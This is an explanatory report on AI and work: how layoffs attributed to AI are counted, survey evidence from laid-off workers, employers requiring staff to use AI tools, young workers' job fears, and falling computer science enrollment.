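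The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It rose from 1,265 in October 2026 to 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can produce a jump like this, so it doesn't mean that AI's ability to replace people grew at the same rate.

Procter & Gamble, the consumer products company, may account for much of November's jump. It intends to cut 20% to 30% of its product supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI, according to *Human Resources Director*. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, doesn't give a count for Procter & Gamble, but reports 16,807 cuts in consumer products that month and 15,790 in Ohio, the company's home state. If most of these were at Procter & Gamble, many of the layoffs counted in 2026 are planned for later years. The company could change those plans or make some of the cuts by not replacing people who leave.

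Companies often give several reasons for job cuts, but Challenger's 2025 figures for each reason add up exactly to the total number of cuts, so each job is counted under only one. The AI figure therefore depends on which reason the firm chooses. Challenger put another 20,219 cuts in 2025 in a separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Including them would raise that year's AI figure by more than a third.

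The count also leaves out layoffs that employers never announce. Employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March 2026, according to government figures that James and Pendell cite. Challenger counted about 61,000 announced cuts that month, equal to 3% of the government's total. Employers attributed 15,341 of those cuts to AI, which was 25% of announced cuts but less than 1% of the government's total. The comparison is rough, because an announced cut may happen months later or not at all, and some unannounced layoffs may involve AI.

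Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, as saying that mass replacement of workers by AI was not visible in labor data. This is compatible with a large number of AI-attributed layoffs, because even if AI had fully caused all 142,393 cuts, they would be a small part of the millions of layoffs in the United States each year.

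### What laid-off workers told Gallup

Gallup's February 2026 survey of more than 23,000 workers included 660 people who were unemployed because their employer had eliminated their job, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*. Gallup asked them to describe the main reason for the layoff in their own words, and 1%, or about seven people, named AI or automation. Most gave broader reasons, such as restructuring, cost-cutting or economic conditions.

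The 1% figure could be slightly low by chance, but the true share is probably not much above 2%. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace management and wellbeing, told reporters that this result surprised him most. "They didn't just blame AI," he said.

The Spokesman-Review contrasts the 1% that laid-off workers reported with a later month in which employers attributed about 40% of announced cuts to AI. This comparison exaggerates the difference between what workers and employers reported. About 80% of Gallup's laid-off workers had lost their jobs within the previous year, so most of those layoffs happened in 2025, when employers attributed 4.5% of announced cuts to AI. Gallup's respondents could also have worked for any employer, including the many that never announce layoffs. In March 2026, cuts attributed to AI were less than 1% of the government's layoff total, which is close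 to what workers reported.

Both employers and workers may still be wrong about AI's role. Employers can gain from exaggerating it, because investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it overhired or lost customers. Lichtenberg writes that nearly 60% of hiring managers reportedly use AI as an excuse for layoffs and hiring freezes because it is better received than the real reasons. Stewart and Tanner argue that this practice, known as AI-washing, may currently be more common than mass job disruption by AI.

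Employers can also have reasons to understate AI's role in layoffs. Stewart and Tanner note that technology executives have retreated from predictions of mass layoffs as they sensed young people's hostility to AI. A company worried about angry customers or nervous staff may prefer to call a layoff a restructuring, even if AI made it possible.

Laid-off workers often don't know how their employer reached the decision. If AI tools let seven people do the work of a ten-person marketing team, the company might merge that team with another and tell three people that their roles no longer exist. Those three would probably tell Gallup that they lost their jobs in a restructuring, which would be true even if AI was the reason for it. Similarly, someone whose employer cut staff to pay for data centers might answer "cost-cutting".

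James and Pendell acknowledge that such answers may hide AI's influence. Workers can also blame AI for a cut that had little to do with it, particularly if their employer used AI as an excuse.

Gallup's method also leaves out people who lost a job and had already found a new one. The 1% figure would be too low if AI mostly displaced skilled office workers who quickly found other jobs, and too high if people displaced by AI had more trouble than others finding work.

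### Why technology workers who used AI had fewer layoffs

Technology workers made up 13% of the laid-off workers in Gallup's survey but only 6% of employed workers. Those who seldom used AI seemed to be at much greater risk. The Spokesman-Review reports that technology workers who used AI less than monthly had an 18% predicted chance of being out of work after a layoff, compared with 6% for those who used it at least monthly. Outside technology, the figures were 5% and 3%, according to NDTV's *Tech Workers Who Don’t Use AI Regularly Face Triple The Layoff Risk*.

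These predictions come from a statistical model that relates layoffs to AI use and other characteristics. The general link between AI use and layoffs remained after Gallup controlled for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. Controlling for age, for example, means comparing people of similar ages. Without this control, if older workers used AI less and also lost their jobs more often, AI users would seem safer even if AI made no difference.

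Gallup doesn't list job performance, seniority or the employer's finances among its controls, so differences in these may explain some of its results. For example, a programmer at a struggling company may have no AI tools because the company can't afford them, then lose her job when it runs out of money. Using AI on her own would not have saved the company. NDTV suggests that early AI adopters may be more engaged and adaptable, so employers might have kept them anyway.

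The figures could also reflect how quickly people found new work. An invented example shows how the same layoff risk could produce Gallup's result:

| Technology workers | AI at least monthly | AI less than monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost their jobs | 200 | 200 |
| Found new jobs before the survey | 140 | 20 |
| Still unemployed at the survey | 60 (6%) | 180 (18%) |

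Both groups face a 20% risk of losing their jobs, but Gallup would find three times as many laid-off workers in the second group. AI users may find work faster because employers want their AI skills or other skills they have. The real difference in rehiring is unlikely to be this large, but even a smaller one would exaggerate the difference in layoff risk.

The 18% and 6% are also hard to reconcile with Gallup's other results. If 13% of the 660 laid-off workers came from technology, that is about 86 people. Technology workers made up about 6% of the employed, or roughly 1,400 people, so about 6% of all technology workers in the survey had lost their jobs and were still unemployed. This overall rate should be higher than the 6% for those who used AI at least monthly, unless very few technology workers used it less often. Weighting or the way the model handles other characteristics may explain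 the mismatch. The threefold gap is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, but it is also based on fewer than 100 laid-off technology workers.

Harter suggested that frequent AI users may get more done, or that employers may be tracking how often staff use AI. If employers penalize low use, using AI could protect someone's job without making them better at it. A stronger study would record workers' AI use first, then see who lost their jobs. An even stronger one would have a large company give AI training to randomly chosen teams before deciding on cuts.

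### What layoffs mean for someone seeking a first job

Layoffs matter to students mainly because they affect job openings. Technology companies had announced 178,450 cuts by the end of November 2026, more than any other industry. Some of those workers will apply for the same jobs as new graduates, and they have more experience. This makes the graduates' search harder whether or not AI caused the cuts.

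The cause of the layoffs matters mainly for future hiring. If AI now does the work, the jobs may not come back, and beginners who trained for them may need to look for a different role. A company that cut staff to pay for AI may hire again when it spends less on data centers, though perhaps for different positions. If a company blamed AI but was actually correcting overhiring, openings could recover when its business does.

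Layoff counts also leave out cuts in entry-level hiring, the main way young people lose opportunities. A company that stops hiring beginners has no layoffs to announce and no laid-off workers for Gallup to interview. The companies that hired fewer juniors after adopting AI may all have done so without laying anyone off because of AI.

U.S. employers hired 5.5 million people in March 2026, nearly three times as many as they laid off, so widespread layoffs don't necessarily mean that jobs are scarce. In Gallup's survey, 34% of workers said their employer was expanding its workforce and 21% said it was shrinking. But these figures cover all kinds of jobs, including many that are no use to a graduate looking for a career. Seasonal work made up about 72% of the hiring plans that employers announced in the first 11 months of 2026.

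Challenger counts job cuts by industry, state and reason, but not by age or experience, so its figures don't show whether AI-attributed cuts fall mostly on young workers. They are more useful for seeing which industries are shrinking. A student deciding whether to train as a programmer would learn much more from how many junior programmers companies are hiring than from how many technology workers they have laid off.

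## Employers' pressure on staff to use AI

About 6% of U.S. workers say their employer requires them to use AI, according to a third-quarter poll by SurveyMonkey (2026) and CNBC. Mandates are too rare to explain most young people's worries about their jobs. But heavy AI users are more likely than occasional users to fear that it will eliminate their job, so employers who push staff to use AI may be making some of them more afraid.

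### What counts as a mandate

Employers often back an AI mandate with tracking or performance reviews. The easiest way to recognize one is to ask what happens to a competent employee who ignores the tools. An invented accounting firm could take any of four approaches:

| Approach | What the firm does | What happens to an accountant who never uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Lets staff use an approved chatbot | Nothing |
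| Encouragement | Asks managers to share tips and praise good uses | Nothing formal, though she may feel out of step |
| Training | Sends everyone on a half-day course | Nothing, once she has taken the course |
| Mandate | Counts log-ins and considers them in promotions | She may miss a promotion |

Encouragement to use AI can be hard to distinguish from a mandate. Even without a written rule, staff may feel they have no choice if the manager who writes their performance reviews praises heavy users in every meeting.

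Heavy use of AI at work doesn't prove that an employer requires it. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that 76% of employed users with an employer-provided subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38% of those on free versions. Employers may have pushed the workers with subscriptions to use AI, or those workers may have asked for subscriptions because they already used AI a lot.

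### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Meta told employees in November 2025 that, starting in 2026, their performance reviews would cover their "AI-driven impact", according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that the policy could affect promotions and bonuses.

Some employees told WIRED that colleagues prompted AI tools repeatedly or frivolously to raise their usage figures. One employee built a leaderboard that gave people labels such as "Token Legend" (tokens are the small units in which companies measure AI use). The employee took it down in April 2026 after details leaked.

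In July, about two dozen employees sued Meta over its May layoffs. They argue that the company unfairly penalized people on health or family leave, who couldn't build up AI usage while away. Meta denies this. In early September, it told staff that reviews would no longer depend on how much they used AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use* (2026). A spokesperson told WIRED that Meta had always judged people on their contributions.

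Accenture, a consulting company with nearly 800,000 employees, began recording some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools in February 2026. It told associate directors and senior managers that it would consider them for leadership roles only if they showed "regular adoption", Fortune (2026) reports. Rogelberg's *If you want to get promoted, you've got to do the things* (2026) reports that Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, publicly defended making AI use a condition of promotion. The rule exempts some European locations and parts of the business with particular contract terms, according to TechRepublic's *Accenture Ties Promotions to AI Adoption* (2026). The Decoder's *Accenture ties promotions to AI tool usage* reports that some employees called the tools "broken slop generators".

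A large medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Less Is More* that many more people tried the assistant after the order, but their monthly query counts clustered at 200. About 31% of the queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work.

Job applicants can face this pressure too. Sharon Freystaetter, the 25-year-old who left a technology job over ethical concerns, looked at openings in the industry again and found that "suddenly everything" required AI use. She told The Verge, in *The more young people use AI, the more they hate it*, that her friends in computer science were "essentially mandated" to use it. Her account is of one person's search in one industry, so it doesn't show how many job advertisements require AI use.

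These cases show that AI mandates exist and can have serious consequences, but not that they mainly affect young workers. Accenture's promotion rule, for example, applies to people well above entry level.

### How common mandates are

Workers and business leaders give very different answers about how common AI mandates are. In SurveyMonkey's poll of workers, 6% said their company required AI, 34% said it was optional, 5% said it was prohibited and 55% said there was no official policy. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026) also found that 6% of workers had to use AI, in a survey of 2,078 people, even though its sample probably included too many AI users. In that sample, 89% had used AI for work, while 37% of SurveyMonkey's respondents never did.

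But 58% of companies require AI use, according to a poll of 1,295 U.S. business leaders described in CXM's *Majority of U.S. Companies Now Require AI Use, Survey Finds*. Part of the gap comes from counting companies instead of workers. The 58% includes 34 percentage points from companies that required AI only for specific positions. A hospital that requires AI only in its billing office, for example, would count as a company with a mandate, although few of its staff face one.

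The other 24 points came from companies that required AI in every role, which is still four times the share of workers who report a mandate. The leaders polled may have come from unusually keen companies, or may have called a strong recommendation a requirement. AIResumeBuilder.com, which ran the poll, also has a commercial interest in promoting the idea that workers need AI. Workers, however, could understate the pressure. A Meta employee in early 2026 might have answered "optional" because no rule ordered her to use a chatbot, even though her review took AI into account. The 6% better estimates how many people know they are under a mandate, but it probably leaves out many who feel pressure.

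There is no comparable figure for Gen Z. If 6% of young workers were under a mandate, and it led all of them to see more risk than benefit in AI at work, the share holding that view would rise by at most 6 points. It rose 11 points between 2025 and 2026. Mandates can't directly account for all of that rise unless they are much more common among young workers, though they could also affect people who only read about them.

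Gallup's 2025 survey of Gen Z is the closest thing to a baseline. It found that 55% of young workers had an employer with no rules about AI, and only 11% described their employer's rules as "extremely clear". About 39% said they were allowed to use AI, 10% said they weren't and 21% didn't know.

Young workers used AI much more when their employers had clear rules about it. Among those whose employers had extremely clear rules that didn't prohibit AI, 55% used it for their jobs at least weekly, compared with 13% of those whose employers had no policy. Workers with less clear policies fell in between, at 26% to 44%. The group with extremely clear rules probably had no more than about 150 people, but the 42-point gap is far too large to be chance.

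Writing clear rules would not necessarily quadruple AI use, because a software company has more reason to write a policy than a restaurant does, and its staff have more use for AI. Gallup found the same pattern among workers who said AI was available for their work. This addresses the restaurant comparison, but not differences in how useful AI is from one office job to another. The evidence also concerns permission to use AI, not requirements to use it.

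### Why employers require it

Employers who think AI saves time have a reason to require staff to use it. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 61% of those who had used AI at work in the previous week said it saved them at least an hour, including 15% who said more than four. Another 10% said it saved no time, and 3% said it added time. These are workers' own estimates, and people who find a tool useful are more likely to have used it in a given week.

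Habit is an obstacle to wider use. O'Brien and Sanders report that 46% of workers who have AI tools available but don't use them say they prefer to keep working as they do now. Learning a tool takes effort at first and the benefits may come only later, so workers may never find out whether it would help them. Temporarily requiring them to use it could get them through the learning period. Some employers may also think it unfair to let a few people keep working slowly while their colleagues take on more.

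This argument is weaker where AI doesn't help much. About four in 10 of the same non-users don't believe AI can be useful for their work, and some are probably right. Many young people start out in service and office support jobs, and Gallup reports that workers in these roles are more likely than others to say AI has had little or no effect on their productivity, or a negative one.

The medical-device company provides the best evidence on how hard employers should push staff to use AI. It later revised its incentives and halved the target to 100 queries a month. Branches made the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare those that had changed with those that hadn't yet. Queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. Sales employees' monthly sales rose by 7%.

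The result, which comes from a single company, supports a modest requirement over a demanding one. It doesn't show that a modest requirement is better than none, because the company never dropped the mandate.

### How pressure could increase fear

The argument that mandates make workers more afraid for their jobs has four steps:

1. An employer requires staff to use a tool that many of them distrust.
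2. They use it more than they would have chosen to.
3. They see it do a growing share of their own tasks.
4. They conclude that the employer could manage without them.

The argument's first step fits young workers, most of whom trust work more when it is done without AI. But their distrust also creates a problem for the argument. A paralegal who thinks the software writes bad contracts should be reassured by its mistakes, unless she expects it to improve or expects her boss to accept bad contracts because they are cheap.

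The second and third steps can fail too. At the medical-device company, staff met part of the target by repeating prompts. Repeating a trivial question teaches a worker little about whether AI can do her job.

The last two steps have better evidence. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports how likely U.S. workers thought they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. Those who used it at work put the chance at 25% on average, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Among users in the same broad occupation and with similar demographics, 10 more hours of weekly use was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. The association is modest, since the median user spent only five hours a week on it.

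Fear also varied with what people used AI for. About 49% of the less fearful users used it to help with writing, compared with 34% of the more fearful. The more fearful were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and technology design. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who use AI for drafts see it as help with their own work, while people who watch it write code see it doing the main part of their job.

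A mandate could also frighten people who never use the tool. Staff may take the order as a sign of what management is planning, particularly if the company is also cutting jobs. Some Meta employees told WIRED they feared that a new AI agent would lead to more job cuts if it made them more productive. Meta was encouraging them to use the agent but not requiring it.

### What happens when the same worker uses more AI

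AI users and non-users are hard to compare because they also differ in other ways, such as occupation. Programmers use AI more than nurses and may have more reason to worry. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* partly addresses this problem by using four waves of workforce surveys from 2023 to early 2026, in which Gallup questioned many of the same people repeatedly.

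In most waves, workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to say their job was *very* likely to disappear within five years because of new technology. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. Only about 3% to 4% of all workers gave this answer, so the great majority of frequent users did not expect to lose their jobs.

Fear was much less closely tied to AI use among workers who felt well treated. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points smaller among those who gave their employer the highest rating for respect than among those who gave a lower rating, and 11.1 points smaller among those who felt that the organization cared about their wellbeing. The abstract of the underlying study, *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), gives a reduction of up to 9.0 points for wellbeing, so the exact size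 is uncertain. The quality of management made little difference to this fear among people who seldom used AI.

Makridis checked the results on respect and care by following the same worker over time. A simplified version of the method treats a worker's fear in any survey as the sum of three parts:

fear = personal baseline + effect of AI use + everything else going on at the time

Subtracting one survey from the next removes the baseline, because it is the same in both:

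change in fear = effect of the change in AI use + change in everything else

Following the same people over time rules out explanations based on lasting differences between them, such as temperament or type of job. Suppose Ana worries about everything and uses AI daily, while Ben is relaxed and hardly uses it. Comparing the two would make it look as if AI causes worry. If neither of them changes between surveys, following each one over time shows no effect of AI.

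It doesn't rule out explanations based on things that change over time. Suppose Ana's company loses its biggest client, tells everyone to use AI and hints at layoffs. Her AI use and her fear would both rise because of the lost client. Hartley and colleagues raise the similar possibility that companies push AI hardest where demand for their products is falling. The cause could also run the other way, with a worker using AI more because she is afraid of falling behind.

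The finding about respect has the same weakness, because someone who hears that her department may close could feel both less respected and more afraid without the lack of respect causing the fear. A company could test this by training randomly chosen managers to explain what AI will mean for their teams, then comparing those teams with the rest.

Makridis also measured how often people used AI, not whether they were required to. The published results cover workers of all ages, with no separate figures for Gen Z. He suggests that support matters most to people with little seniority and a short track record, which describes most of Gen Z.

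### How people can like AI and still fear for their jobs

Gallup's Gen Z survey seems to suggest the opposite, since daily users felt far more positive about AI than non-users did. Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* also reports that workers who use AI are much less worried about their own careers.

The results differ partly because the Gen Z survey asked about feelings toward AI in general, and many of its daily users were students. A 16-year-old can enjoy using a chatbot for homework without having a job at risk. Even so, 29% of daily users in the 2025 survey said AI made them anxious.

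Working adults can also find AI useful while seeing it as a threat to their jobs. Scott Segal, a 53-year-old social worker whom O'Brien and Sanders interviewed, regularly uses AI to find health care resources for his patients but believes it could soon replace him. The time AI saves can be both welcome and threatening. If it saves a translator three hours a day, she may be glad, but her employer decides whether to let her go home early, give her more work or employ fewer translators.

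SurveyMonkey's results suggest that frequent use divides people instead of moving them all in one direction:

| How often workers use AI at work | Feel more secure in their job because of AI | Feel less secure because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 27% | 22% |
| Weekly | 10% | 25% |
| Once a month or less | 3% | 24% |
| Never | 4% | 10% |

Daily users were more than twice as likely as non-users to feel less secure, but also nearly seven times as likely to feel more secure. A question only about losing one's job, like the one Makridis used, doesn't capture that increase in security. The table doesn't fully match his results, though, because daily users were no more likely to feel less secure than people who used AI once a month.

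How much a worker gains from AI may explain who ends up on which side. Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports on a December 2025 survey in which workers rated how far AI had made them more productive. After adjusting for age, industry, income and other characteristics, the researchers estimated these chances of worrying about losing a job to AI:

| "I feel more productive" since AI arrived | Worried about losing their job | Faced new, unmanageable expectations |
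|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 6% | 2% |
| Neutral | 21% | 19% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 9% |

People in the first row mostly had jobs that AI barely affected. Those in the last row used AI and benefited from it, but they made up only 6% of the sample, probably fewer than 80 people. The most worried people were in the middle of the table. They had given some tasks to AI without becoming clearly more productive, and their employers often expected more of them anyway.

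A mandate could easily put a reluctant worker in that middle group. The cheerful daily users in Gallup's survey mostly chose to use AI, presumably because it suited them and their work. Requiring a reluctant worker to use it daily won't necessarily make her as cheerful about it. Jones (2026) adds in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs in the first place, which may account for some of their confidence.

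### How young workers respond

In the June 2026 Seramount survey that Lin describes, 18% of Gen Z workers were interested in building their AI skills, compared with 36% of millennials, 43% of baby boomers and 46% of Gen Xers. The survey covered only white-collar staff at companies with at least 500 employees, so it left out young people in small businesses and most of those in shops and restaurants.

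Most of the Gen Z employees (58%) already used AI in their jobs, almost the same share as baby boomers (60%), so the 18% isn't a sign of mass refusal. Some may feel they already know enough, but many may see little to gain, since only 30% said AI helped them work more efficiently, compared with about half of older colleagues.

About 22% of Gen Z workers worried that using AI would make others question their skills, at least twice the share in any older group. Only 27% felt comfortable admitting that they had used AI for a task, compared with 47% to 53% of older colleagues. Under a mandate, an employer records AI use to a worker's credit even if she would rather her colleagues didn't know about it.

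Her worry has some basis. Jessica Reif, now at the Wharton business school, and two colleagues ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. They described employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no specified help. Participants judged those helped by AI to be less competent, less diligent and lazier. The effect was the same for employees of all ages. Reif argues that it could still hurt beginners more, because senior employees have years of results to offset it.

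In SurveyMonkey's poll, 35% of workers said employers should prohibit junior staff from using AI, and 9% would let them use it without restrictions. Yet in a worldwide survey of 3,001 professionals by the London School of Economics and the consulting firm Protiviti, 48% worried about being judged for using AI too little and 20% about being judged for using it. Avoiding AI may also be risky, since technology workers who rarely used it were more likely to be out of work after a layoff.

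A few young people try to avoid the pressure altogether. Meg Aubuchon, a 27-year-old art teacher in Los Angeles, told The Verge that she wanted a career in which she would never have to use AI, even if it paid less.

In one of Reif's experiments, managers who seldom used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it every day. Graduates usually can't tell which kind of manager will read their application, so it is hard for them to know whether to mention that they use AI.

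## How students are adjusting their studies and career plans

In October 2025, 16% of U.S. college students told Gallup that they had changed their major or field of study because of AI. A year later, undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science programs was down more than 12%. Younger students have become more confident that they will know how to use AI, but they are not clearly more likely to expect to have a job that requires it.

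### What school students expect

The 2025 and 2026 Gen Z surveys both asked how much respondents agreed with statements about AI skills and speed. The last column uses the margins for comparing the two surveys.

| Who answered | Statement | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-12 students | Will need to know AI for study after high school | 47% | 52% | +5 | ±6.3 |
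| K-12 students | Will need to know AI for their job or career | 45% | 48% | +3 | ±6.3 |
| K-12 students | Will know how to use AI in daily life after high school | 44% | 56% | +12 | ±6.3 |
| All Gen Z | AI tools can help them get work done faster | 66% | 56% | −10 | ±4.3 |
| All Gen Z | AI can help them learn faster | 53% | 46% | −7 | ±4.3 |

The rise in confidence is the only statistically significant change in the students' answers. Gallup writes that an "increased majority" expect to need AI skills for further study, but this group was a minority in 2025, and the 5-point rise falls just short of significance even at the 90% confidence level.

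About half of students did not agree that they would need AI at work. Many may not have thought about it much. Among the 59% who had talked to their parents about AI, 57% (about a third of all K-12 students) had discussed its importance for careers, and 79% had discussed the risk of relying on it too much.

The 56% who expect to know how to use AI agreed with a statement about daily life, so a student who plans trips with a chatbot could agree without being able to check a contract that AI drafted. Gallup suggests that changes at school may explain some of the new confidence, since the share of students whose school has rules on AI rose from 51% to 74%. But only 28% said their school provided AI tools for schoolwork, so many students are probably learning to use them elsewhere.

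### Career readiness

Gen Zers are much less confident about what AI will do to their learning. Eight in 10 think AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster is likely to make learning more difficult, including 34% who think it very likely. The question did not cover software designed to teach, such as a tutoring program. 38% expect AI to hurt their creativity and 42% expect it to hurt their critical thinking; neither share was higher than in 2025.

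These doubts suggest a fear of not having learned the skills for a job, which is separate from the fear that AI will eliminate the job.

Suppose two accounting graduates start the same junior job. One went to a college that banned AI, and she takes a day to do work her colleagues finish in an hour. The other used AI for every assignment and can't tell when the software has put a cost in the wrong year. AI hasn't taken their jobs, and a better job market wouldn't make them more competent. More AI in the classroom would have helped the first graduate but might have made the second even more dependent on it.

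*Most College Students Use AI, Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies* (Price, 2026) reports that nearly three in 10 students in a Lumina Foundation and Gallup survey said their school gave them too little AI training, including 39% at schools that prohibit AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that 63% of faculty thought the class of 2025 had left their school with little or no preparation for using AI in a job. But in a survey by Elon University and AAC&U, an association of American colleges, 90% of faculty worried that generative AI would weaken students' critical thinking (AAC&U & Elon University, 2026). That survey did not use a random sample.

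Fewer entry-level openings could also make people less ready for later jobs, because beginners develop much of their judgment at work.

### How many college students reconsidered their major

Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which works to widen access to higher education, released their results on AI in April 2026. Gallup surveyed 3,801 students online from October 2 to 31, 2025. Of these, 2,368 were pursuing a bachelor's degree and 1,433 an associate degree, which usually takes two years. These students were part of a larger study, Lumina Foundation and Gallup's *Valued but Out of Reach* (2026), which also covered students seeking certificates.

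The respondents were aged 18 to 59, so some were too old to be Gen Z. They came from an opt-in online panel, according to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, so the results have no meaningful margin of error, unlike those of the Gen Z survey.

Gallup asked how much, if at all, students had considered changing their major or field of study "because of the impact AI might have". This wording, from a chart in Zhang and Johnson's *AI has students rethinking their majors*, doesn't mention jobs or specify whether the impact is good or bad. A student considering a move into AI because it looks promising could give the same answer as one who wants to get away from it.

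News reports gave the result as either 42% or "almost half", and both are correct. The lower figure is the share of bachelor's students who had given a change at least a fair amount of thought. Among associate degree students it was 56%. Combining the two groups in proportion to their size gives the overall figure:

(2,368 × 42% + 1,433 × 56%) ÷ 3,801 = 47%

Only 14% of all students had thought about it "a great deal", while 33% said "a fair amount", according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026). Men were much more likely than women to have considered a change (60% to 38%). The differences between fields were just as large:

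| Current field | Considered changing at least "a fair amount" |
|---|---|
| Vocational | 71% |
| Technology | 70% |
| Business | 54% |
| Humanities | 54% |
| Engineering | 52% |
| Health care | 34% |
| Natural sciences | 34% |

The high figure for vocational students is surprising, since many young people think hands-on trades are safe from AI. Some of these students may have been considering switching from one trade to another.

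### How many actually changed

Sixteen percent of students said they had already changed because of AI. The share was 13% among bachelor's students and 19% among associate degree students, and it was highest among those now in vocational (26%) and technology (25%) programs.

Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* explains that the last two figures group switchers by their current program, not the one they left. A student who left computer science for nursing would count under health care. A quarter of technology students had therefore moved into technology from another field, or switched between technology programs, because of AI. The published results don't show how many students left each field.

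Many of these students might have changed majors anyway. Among students who started college in 2011–12 and declared a major, about 30% changed it within three years, according to NCES, the U.S. government's education statistics center. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2025) found that 47% of graduates who started in fall 2017 had changed their primary major. Both groups chose their majors largely or entirely before ChatGPT existed.

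AI could be redirecting students who would have switched majors anyway, without making switching more common. To find out, Gallup would need to ask every student whether they had changed majors and why, then compare the overall rate with earlier ones.

### What enrollment data show

The National Student Clearinghouse collects enrollment records from most U.S. colleges. Its figures for fall 2026 are in National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026):

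| Program level | Computer and information science | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year undergraduate | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Two-year undergraduate | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Computing enrollment shrank even though undergraduate enrollment as a whole rose 0.6%. *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026) reports that the figures come from about 46% of institutions and will probably change when the final report appears in January. The revision may be small, because a year earlier *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall* (Picciano) reported a preliminary decline of 7.7% at four-year colleges, and the final figure was 8.1%.

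That 8.1% decline was already the largest one-year drop for any major since at least 2020, according to Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*. Together, the two declines would leave four-year computing programs almost a fifth smaller than in fall 2024.

The enrollment figures fit the survey, in which technology students were among the most likely to consider leaving their major, but they don't confirm that those students left. A computer science department with 100 students in each of four years would shrink from 400 students to 350, or 12.5%, if its next entering class had 50 students and nobody switched out. It would shrink by the same amount if the entering class stayed at 100 and one student in eight left the major.

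Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its senior class and 34 in its junior class (MarketWatch, 2026). The difference seems to come more from fewer students choosing the subject than from current majors leaving it.

Some students are studying computing without majoring in it. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports that enrollment in computer science classes fell about 4.6% at the average school in 2025–26, based on economist Jacob Light's examination of course records from 1,019 colleges. In fall 2025, the number of computer science majors at four-year colleges dropped by nearly twice that percentage. The samples differ, but students from other departments could account for part of the gap. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that Northwestern University's computer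 science department is teaching more of these students while its number of incoming majors declines.

Enrollment has grown most clearly in health professions, where the number of undergraduates rose in spring 2026 for the third year in a row, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights*. That growth began before the sharp drop in computing, so students leaving computer science can't be its only cause. Engineering also grew that spring, the National Student Clearinghouse reports, and life sciences programs at four-year colleges had added nearly 23,000 undergraduates the previous fall.

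### Causes other than AI

Pierfrancesco Mei, a Goldman Sachs economist, interprets the enrollment changes as students avoiding careers that AI threatens. A forum post by jedishrfu (2026), *Forbes Daily Newsletter*, quotes him as saying that enrollment rose about 3% on average in majors linked to jobs with low AI risk and strong recent growth. Students could have chosen those majors because of the job growth rather than the low AI risk.

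Besides AI, a fall in international students could explain the decline in graduate computing enrollment. Matthew Holsapple, senior director of research at the National Student Clearinghouse, named both as causes of the decline in computing, according to Michigan Public (2026). International graduate enrollment across all subjects fell 4.3% in spring 2026. But the number of international undergraduates rose 3.9%, the Clearinghouse reports, while computing enrollment at four-year colleges fell 8.4%. Visa problems for international students therefore explain the graduate decline better than the undergraduate one, unless international undergraduates were also avoiding computing.

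New limits on graduate student loans took effect this academic year and may have added to the decline, but they came too late to explain the 14.0% drop in graduate computing enrollment in fall 2025. Quinn (2026) reports in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* that the number of new full-time graduate students across science, engineering and health also fell about 10% that fall. Total graduate enrollment in those fields fell by less than 3%, though, so computing did much worse than the group as a whole.

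Apart from AI, the most plausible explanation for falling undergraduate enrollment in computer science is a correction after a long boom. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell 17% the next year to 555, still nearly twice the 2015 figure. Enrollment in the subject has risen and fallen before, and technology layoffs could deter applicants whether or not AI caused them.

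AI probably contributed to the decline, since students say they are adjusting their plans because of it and the decline is steepest in the field where they hear most about AI doing the work. But the data on the decline don't include students' reasons, and a student who avoids computer science because junior programmers can't find jobs may not know how much AI has to do with the lack of jobs.

### Whether switching fields makes sense

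Fortune (2026) reports that Josephine Timperman, a 20-year-old student at Miami University in Ohio, switched from business analytics to marketing because she worried that AI could easily automate the basic statistics and coding she was learning. She chose marketing to build critical thinking and interpersonal skills.

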